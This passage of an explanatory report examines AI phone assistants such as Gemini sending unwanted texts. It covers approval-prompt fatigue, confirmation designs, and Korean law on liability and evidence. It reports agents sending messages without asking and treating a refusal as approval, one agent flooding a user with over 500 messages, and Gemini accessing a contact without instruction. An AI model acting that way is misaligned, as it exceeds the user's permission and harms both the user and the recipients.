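Even a perfect confirmation step depends on the person answering it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

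A 93% approval rate doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes. If 7% of the proposed actions were unwanted and users refused exactly those, they would approve 93% and make no errors. If 14% were unwanted, the same approval rate would mean users had approved at least half of the unwanted ones. Measuring wrong approvals would require knowing what each user wanted, which a company's logs rarely include.

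In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported signs that people tire of being asked for approval. New users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Some had apparently moved from checking each step to monitoring its work overall and stepping in when something looked wrong. That works for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but much less well for a text that has already reached someone's phone.

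Older research on computer warnings explains why repeated prompts lose their effect. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process images fell sharply when a person saw the same warning a second time, and fell less when the warning's appearance kept changing. In *Android Permissions*, Felt and colleagues (2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation.

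People do heed some warnings, though. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt studied millions of warnings in two web browsers. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about insecure connections, but only about a quarter of those about malware and phishing. A warning's design, how often it appears and how serious it sounds can all affect whether people click through it.

Habit is a poor explanation for A's case. By A's account, the request was so unexpected that A noticed it and objected.

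### What the two kinds of error add up to

An invented example shows how agents' failures to ask combine with users' mistaken approvals. Suppose agents are about to send 10,000 messages their users don't want. The agents ask first in 95% of cases, and users wrongly approve 5% of the requests they see.

- The agents send 500 messages without asking.
- They ask about the other 9,500, and users wrongly approve 475.
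- In total, 975 unwanted messages go out, or nearly one in ten.

More than half of those messages go out without a question, so even perfectly attentive users could not have stopped them. Other invented rates give these totals:

| Agent asks | Users wrongly approve | Sent without asking | Sent after a wrong approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 500 | 475 | 975 |
| 99% | 5% | 100 | 495 | 595 |
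| 95% | 1% | 500 | 95 | 595 |
| 100% | 5% | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 95% | 50% | 500 | 4,750 | 5,250 |

Raising the rate at which the agent asks from 95% to 99% helps exactly as much as cutting wrong approvals from 5% to 1%. A developer can raise that rate by making the agent ask about more things, but users who see more prompts will probably read each one less carefully and approve more by mistake. In the last row, where users approve half of the unwanted requests out of habit, having the agent ask more often would make almost no difference.

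The example also leaves out A's complaint. At the original rates, users refuse 9,025 of the requests. If the software wrongly treated 1% of those refusals as approval, it would send about 90 more messages. A developer who tested only whether the agent asks would not detect them.

### Three ways to ask

The three designs below differ mainly in what counts as approval.

| Design | What it does well | What can still go wrong | Cost to the user |
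|---|---|---|---|
| A reply in the chat | Works by voice; the user can ask for changes in the same sentence | The model misreads the reply, or never asks | A short answer for each message |
| A separate button that shows the recipient and the text | Only a tap sends the message; the user can check both details | A mistaken tap, or a tap out of habit | A look at the screen and a tap |
| A delay with an undo button | Can catch mistakes after approval, and messages the agent sent without asking | The user doesn't notice in time | Every message arrives late |

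A reply in the chat is the most convenient way to confirm a message, but the least reliable. It suits a driver or someone with wet hands, and people can answer "yes, but make it politer" without starting again. To prevent misreadings, a stricter version could accept only a few fixed phrases, such as "send it", and treat everything else as a refusal. This would be slightly annoying, but it would have stopped A's message if A remembers the exchange correctly.

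A separate button also prevents misreadings, provided the model can't send the message itself. The button should be well away from the one that submits a chat reply. If each confirmation takes three seconds, someone who sends twenty texts a day spends a minute a day confirming them. That seems like little time for an individual, but interruptions matter more to a business that runs long automated tasks. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* pointed out that they could reduce the savings from using a cheap model.

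With a delay, the message goes out unless the user objects. Gmail already offers a delay of up to 30 seconds for email. For SMS, the phone would have to hold the text before passing it to the mobile operator. A delay on every message would also cover those that the agent failed to ask about. In the invented example, if users caught half of the 975 messages in time, the total would fall to about 488.

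The delay doesn't help someone who has put the phone down, so it should be added to the approval button rather than replace it. It could last perhaps ten seconds, with a "send now" option for people in a hurry. Most texts can wait that long, but in a quick exchange the pause would soon become irritating, and many users would turn it off.

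## Korean courts and law on messages blamed on an AI

In February 2025, a court in Busan fined a man 5 million won, roughly US$3,500, for sending a victim 103 emails, some with screenshots of videos showing sexual acts (case 2024GoDan1071). His lawyer told the court that the emails seemed to have gone out "due to a malfunction in the artificial intelligence program on the mobile device". According to The Asia Business Daily's *"AI Did It"... But It Was a Lie After All*, the lawyer and the defendant could not prove what the AI had done or how, and they did not demonstrate it in court.

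The defence had other weaknesses. The emails apparently dated from 2023, before Google released the Gemini app for Android in February 2024. Phone assistants could already send dictated messages, but one that wrote and sent emails unasked would have been remarkable. The number of emails doesn't by itself rule out a malfunction, since OpenClaw sent Chris Boyd and his wife over 500 messages. But the malfunction would also have had to pick out sexual screenshots and send them to the victim.

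### Other defendants who blamed an AI

In one of three more cases the newspaper describes, a man accused of posting a murder threat in an online community in 2024 argued that an AI might have written one of the comments, so the indictment had not properly identified a victim. The English article doesn't make clear whose comment this was, but the argument makes most sense if it came from the target of the threat. The Cheonan Branch of the Daejeon District Court found the claim hard to accept, given how the commenter had responded and how anonymous communities work (2025GoHap11).

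In the other two cases, the defendants said an AI had manipulated the video evidence. One had assaulted a person who was filming him smoking in the street, and the Seoul Central District Court fined him 500,000 won in July 2025. The other had assaulted a police officer in a lift. The Ansan Branch of the Suwon District Court convicted him on the officer's testimony and other evidence.

Only the Busan defendant blamed an AI for sending his messages, so there is little case law. The lawyer Junho Kwak told the newspaper that courts still require "objective and scientific evidence" for such claims. A Korean defendant doesn't have to prove that a program malfunctioned, because the prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But a court can dismiss a possibility that nothing supports, so in practice the defendant has to provide some evidence of a malfunction.

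That is reasonable, because the excuse is easy to invent. If saying "the AI did it" were enough, hardly anyone could be convicted of threatening or harassing people by text. But an honest user might have no better evidence than the Busan defendant had. The excuse has also become more believable since 2023, because Google now advertises an assistant that sends texts. A judge can no longer treat it as far-fetched, though it will still usually be false.

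Another lawyer, Yongwoo Cho, said that when a defendant disputes a video, investigators should look for further evidence, such as public transport card records. For a disputed text, the equivalent would be to obtain the assistant's records before they expire.

### Who holds the records

Three parties may hold evidence about a text sent through Gemini.

| Holder | What it keeps | How long | What the record leaves open |
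|---|---|---|---|
| The phone | The text, the number and the time | Until someone deletes it | Whether the user approved the text |
| The mobile carrier | The numbers and the time, but generally not the wording | 12 months under Korean rules | Whether a person or a program sent it |
| Google | The chat, and possibly the tool call and the approval | 18 months by default, or 72 hours with Keep Activity off | How the user approved it, if Google did not record that |

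Android's message store also has a field for the app that created each sent text. Ordinary texting apps don't display it, but a forensic examiner could read it. Finding the Google app listed there would support a claim that Gemini was involved, but finding the texting app would be little evidence either way, since Gemini sends texts through that app.

The Busan judgment came more than a year after the emails. By then, a carrier would normally have deleted its record of a text, and Google would have deleted any chat from an account with Keep Activity off. Someone who expects a dispute should therefore export the chat immediately.

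A user can also ask Google for records, because Korea's Personal Information Protection Act gives people a right to see the data a company holds about them. In April 2023 the Supreme Court largely sided with Korean activists who had demanded that Google disclose whether it had passed their data to US intelligence agencies. This right is useful only while the data exist, and a company might argue that some internal logs are not the user's personal data.

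Businesses can prepare better than individuals, few of whom will closely monitor the assistant on their own phone. 박 (2026) reported in *법무법인 세종 "AI 에이전트, 개인정보 유출 위험 줄여야"* that the law firm Shin & Kim advised companies to limit their agents' access and continuously check the agents' activity history.

### Criminal intent

Most crimes in Korea require intent. Under Article 13 of the Criminal Act, people are generally not punishable if they were unaware of the facts that make up the offence. Someone whose AI assistant texts a threat without their knowledge has not committed intimidation, even if they were careless with the settings, because negligent intimidation is not an offence.

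Some of the disagreement between A and Google is therefore irrelevant to criminal law. Google's reply was about whether A had approved the message, but a criminal court would consider whether A meant to send it. A would not have meant to send it if the tap was a mistake or if A's objection was misread.

Intent can include knowingly accepting a likely result. A user who sees an agent sending abusive messages and leaves it running could therefore have trouble blaming the software for the messages it sends afterward.

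A's text was probably not a crime, because it was a false confession to a private acquaintance, not a false report to the police. Money Today's *Broadcasting, Media and Communications Commission to Impose Fines Up to 6%* (2026) describes planned fines of up to 6% of revenue for illegal spam, but the Korean rules on unwanted advertising don't apply to A's text because it wasn't advertising anything.

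### Whether the text counts as the user's own

Civil law gives more weight to how a message looks to the person who receives it. The central concept is the declaration of intent, a statement meant to have a legal effect, such as accepting an offer or dismissing an employee. A text reading "I'll take the flat at the price you asked" could be a declaration of intent. Despite its name, the declaration of illegal entry was not one, because it created no rights or duties between A and the acquaintance.

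Most Korean contracts need no paper or signature, so a text message can be enough to form one. The Framework Act on Electronic Documents and Transactions, the main law on electronic messages, has covered all information in electronic form since 2012. In *전자문서 및 전자거래 기본법의 재평가*, Kim (2016) pointed out that this includes texts, chat messages and voicemail, and doubted that lawmakers had understood how much they were changing. In 2015 the Supreme Court relied partly on the wider wording when it ruled that an email can sometimes satisfy the requirement to dismiss an employee in writing.

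Under the Civil Act, a promise to guarantee someone else's debt has no effect if it is made electronically, unless the guarantor makes it as part of their business. A text sent by Gemini therefore couldn't make an ordinary user the guarantor of a friend's loan.

#### Messages that a program sends automatically

Article 7(1) of the Framework Act treats a declaration of intent as the originator's if it was sent by a program set up to send and receive electronic documents automatically. This rule suits a shop whose computer reorders stock when the shelves run low. The shop chose the system and benefits from it, and the supplier can't be expected to check whether a person looked at each order.

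Article 7(1), which makes the user responsible for automatic messages, fits Gemini less well. Gemini is supposed to wait for the user's approval, so a lawyer could argue that it is not an automatic sender. But that argument is weakest when Gemini skips the confirmation step, because the text then more closely resembles an automatic message.

*전자 계약 과 전자 문서* (2016), a set of Korea University lecture notes, criticises the provision for reading as though the user could never rebut it, when it should be only a presumption. The notes also criticise it for omitting a condition in the UN model law on which Korea based it, that the system must have been "programmed by, or on behalf of, the originator". A could argue that Google had programmed Gemini for its users in general and not on A's behalf, but would first have to persuade a court to read the missing condition into the Korean law.

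#### When the recipient may rely on a message

Article 7(2) lets the recipient of a message sent without authority treat it as the named sender's in two situations. In the first, the recipient has checked the message by a procedure agreed in advance with the named sender, such as a bank's password system. In the second, the actual sender's relationship with the named sender gave the recipient good reason to believe that the named sender wanted the message sent.

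The Supreme Court interpreted the second rule broadly in March 2018 (2017Da257395). Fraudsters had offered people fake part-time work for a bank, collected their personal details and used them to obtain digital certificates in the victims' names. They then borrowed 6 to 15 million won in each victim's name and withdrew it. Two lower courts held that the victims did not owe the money. The Supreme Court overturned the appeal ruling, holding that the lenders could normally rely on a certificate even if the application had been sent against the person's will.

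Kim (2018), in *전자문서법 제7조와 표현대리*, objected that the court had ignored the required relationship. He argued that the rule should follow the doctrine of apparent authority, which holds people responsible for an unauthorised act only if they helped make it look authorised. A parent who gives a child a banking password may have helped in this way, but the victim of a thief has not.

Kim's approach would protect the fraud victims better than it would protect A. The victims had no idea that anyone was applying for loans, whereas an assistant's user has installed it or left it switched on, and has let it send texts from their number. A recipient could argue that this created the appearance of authority. The comparison isn't exact, because Gemini is not a person who can hold authority.

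The 2018 ruling shows that a Korean court may hold people to an electronic message they never wanted to send. It doesn't decide whether they are bound by an ordinary text, though, because it depended on certificates whose special legal status Korea abolished in December 2020, and such a text has no certificate.

#### Taking the message back

Under Article 7(3), a recipient can't rely on the rules in Article 7(2) once the named sender has told them that the message is not genuine and they have had reasonable time to act. Someone who finds that Gemini has accepted an offer should therefore contact the recipient immediately. The Civil Act also lets people cancel a declaration made because of an important mistake, unless they were grossly negligent.

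The lecture notes explain that a 2005 UN convention helps a person who makes an input error in the other party's automated system and gets no chance to correct it. The Gemini case is the reverse, because the automated system belongs to the sender's side.

### Whether Google would have to pay

A might want compensation from Google, even though the text created no contract. The Product Liability Act does not require the injured person to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but it covers only manufactured or processed movable goods, and it is doubtful that an app or an online AI service qualifies. The Act also covers only harm to life, health or property, not embarrassment.

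The European Union has gone further with its revised product liability directive, which expressly covers software and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. It applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. An article in the journal of KISO (2025), a Korean internet industry body, discusses what the directive could mean for Korea. Even under the European rules, A would need to show more than embarrassment, such as medically recognised psychological harm. The disclosure rule might be more useful, because Google holds the best records.

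An ordinary negligence claim under the Civil Act can cover emotional distress, so it fits A's harm better. A would have to prove that Google was at fault and that the fault caused the message, which again depends on the missing records. Damages for one embarrassing text would probably be small, and few people would sue over it.

The Personal Information Protection Act is the most promising of these laws. Google handled at least A's conversation and the acquaintance's name and number. If A could show that Google used these data beyond what A had agreed to, A could claim compensation, and Google would have to prove that it had not acted intentionally or negligently. If Google had a record of a valid approval, the claim would probably fail.

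A recent statement by Song Kyung-hee, head of the Personal Information Protection Commission, the government's privacy regulator, would help A's argument. *송경희 개보위원장 "AI 에이전트, 최소한의 개인정보에만 접근해야"* (안, 2026) reports that Song said on December 7, 2026 that an agent should access only the minimum information it needs to carry out an instruction. Accessing more could amount to collecting data without consent. A says there was no instruction to contact anyone, so on this principle Gemini had no reason to look up the acquaintance's number.

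Mediation would be cheaper than a lawsuit. The Framework Act provides for a committee to mediate disputes over electronic documents and transactions, and the contents list published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2020) includes an article on requests for data. It is unclear whether the committee would accept a dispute about a private text.

### The AI Basic Act

Korea's AI Basic Act, its first general law on AI, took effect on January 22, 2026, a week before the date given in the newspaper's report on Gemini. A's text may have gone out before the law took effect, in which case the Act would not apply to it. The Act's main duties would work as follows for later incidents.

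| Duty | Would it cover an unwanted text from Gemini? |
|---|---|
| Tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI | It covers Gemini, but the user already knows |
| Label what the AI generates | Arguably, though it is unclear how far the label must follow a text that leaves the app |
| Manage the risks of models trained with very large amounts of computing power | Possibly, but it does not specifically require a confirmation step |
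| Provide human oversight and keep records for "high-impact" AI | No, because this covers fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending |

The last duty would have been the most useful to A because it covers both the approval and the evidence. But lawmakers limited it to systems that can seriously affect people's safety or basic rights, and it is not obvious that an assistant that texts friends belongs in the same category as a medical device. A label would have helped the acquaintance more than A, because "Written by Gemini" under a confession to a border crime would have given the acquaintance a reason to ask about the message before worrying.

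The duties fall on "AI business operators", not on people who use an assistant privately. BSA's *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 하위법령 및 가이드라인(안)* (2025), a submission from a software industry association, describes industry fears that the duties would hold back innovation and investment. Fines are capped at 30 million won (about US$20,000), a modest sum for a company of Google's size, and the government said it would not impose any for at least the first year.

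### What regulators have done

No Korean regulator seems to have announced an investigation, an order or a warning about the Gemini reports, which is not very surprising given how limited the public evidence is. Regulators have instead been working on AI agents in general.

The privacy commission plans to publish a guide to agents and personal data in December 2026. To prepare for it, a professor at the Korean university KAIST surveyed 15 organisations that develop or use AI. 최 (2026) reports in *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대* that the organisations commonly required a person's final approval before an agent made a payment, changed personal data or sent information outside the organisation. Some used a separate system to control outside access so that the model could not decide this itself. Eight said it was legally uncertain who is responsible, and seven were unsure how much of a user's authority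 an agent could take over.

The professor recommended that the guide specify which tasks an agent may do without approval, how long companies should keep records, and how developers, service providers and suppliers of outside tools should share responsibility. Clear rules on records would help people in A's position most, but the guide would not have the force of law. Song said it would mainly clarify how existing privacy law applies.

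According to Cornelißen's *Südkorea macht Regeln für autonome KI-Agenten* (2026), the Korea Internet & Security Agency is preparing security guidance, including a risk checklist, for companies that deploy AI agents. Ten government bodies began meeting in June 2026 to coordinate their response to AI crime. Shin & Kim's *AI 범죄 대응 범부처 협의체 출범* (2026) lists their concerns as sexual deepfakes, false advertising and financial fraud, all of which involve people deliberately misusing AI.

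Some organisations have stopped accepting AI agents as representatives of their users. Nam (2026), in *AI agents bring convenience to consumers, headaches to businesses, government*, reports that the Korea Consumer Agency barred agents from consumers' case information after some had called to ask about cases. The three big mobile carriers blocked one agent, Pickle, from their call centres. These organisations could refuse agents because they knew, or could find out, that an agent was calling. A's acquaintance could not do the same because the message looked like an ordinary text.
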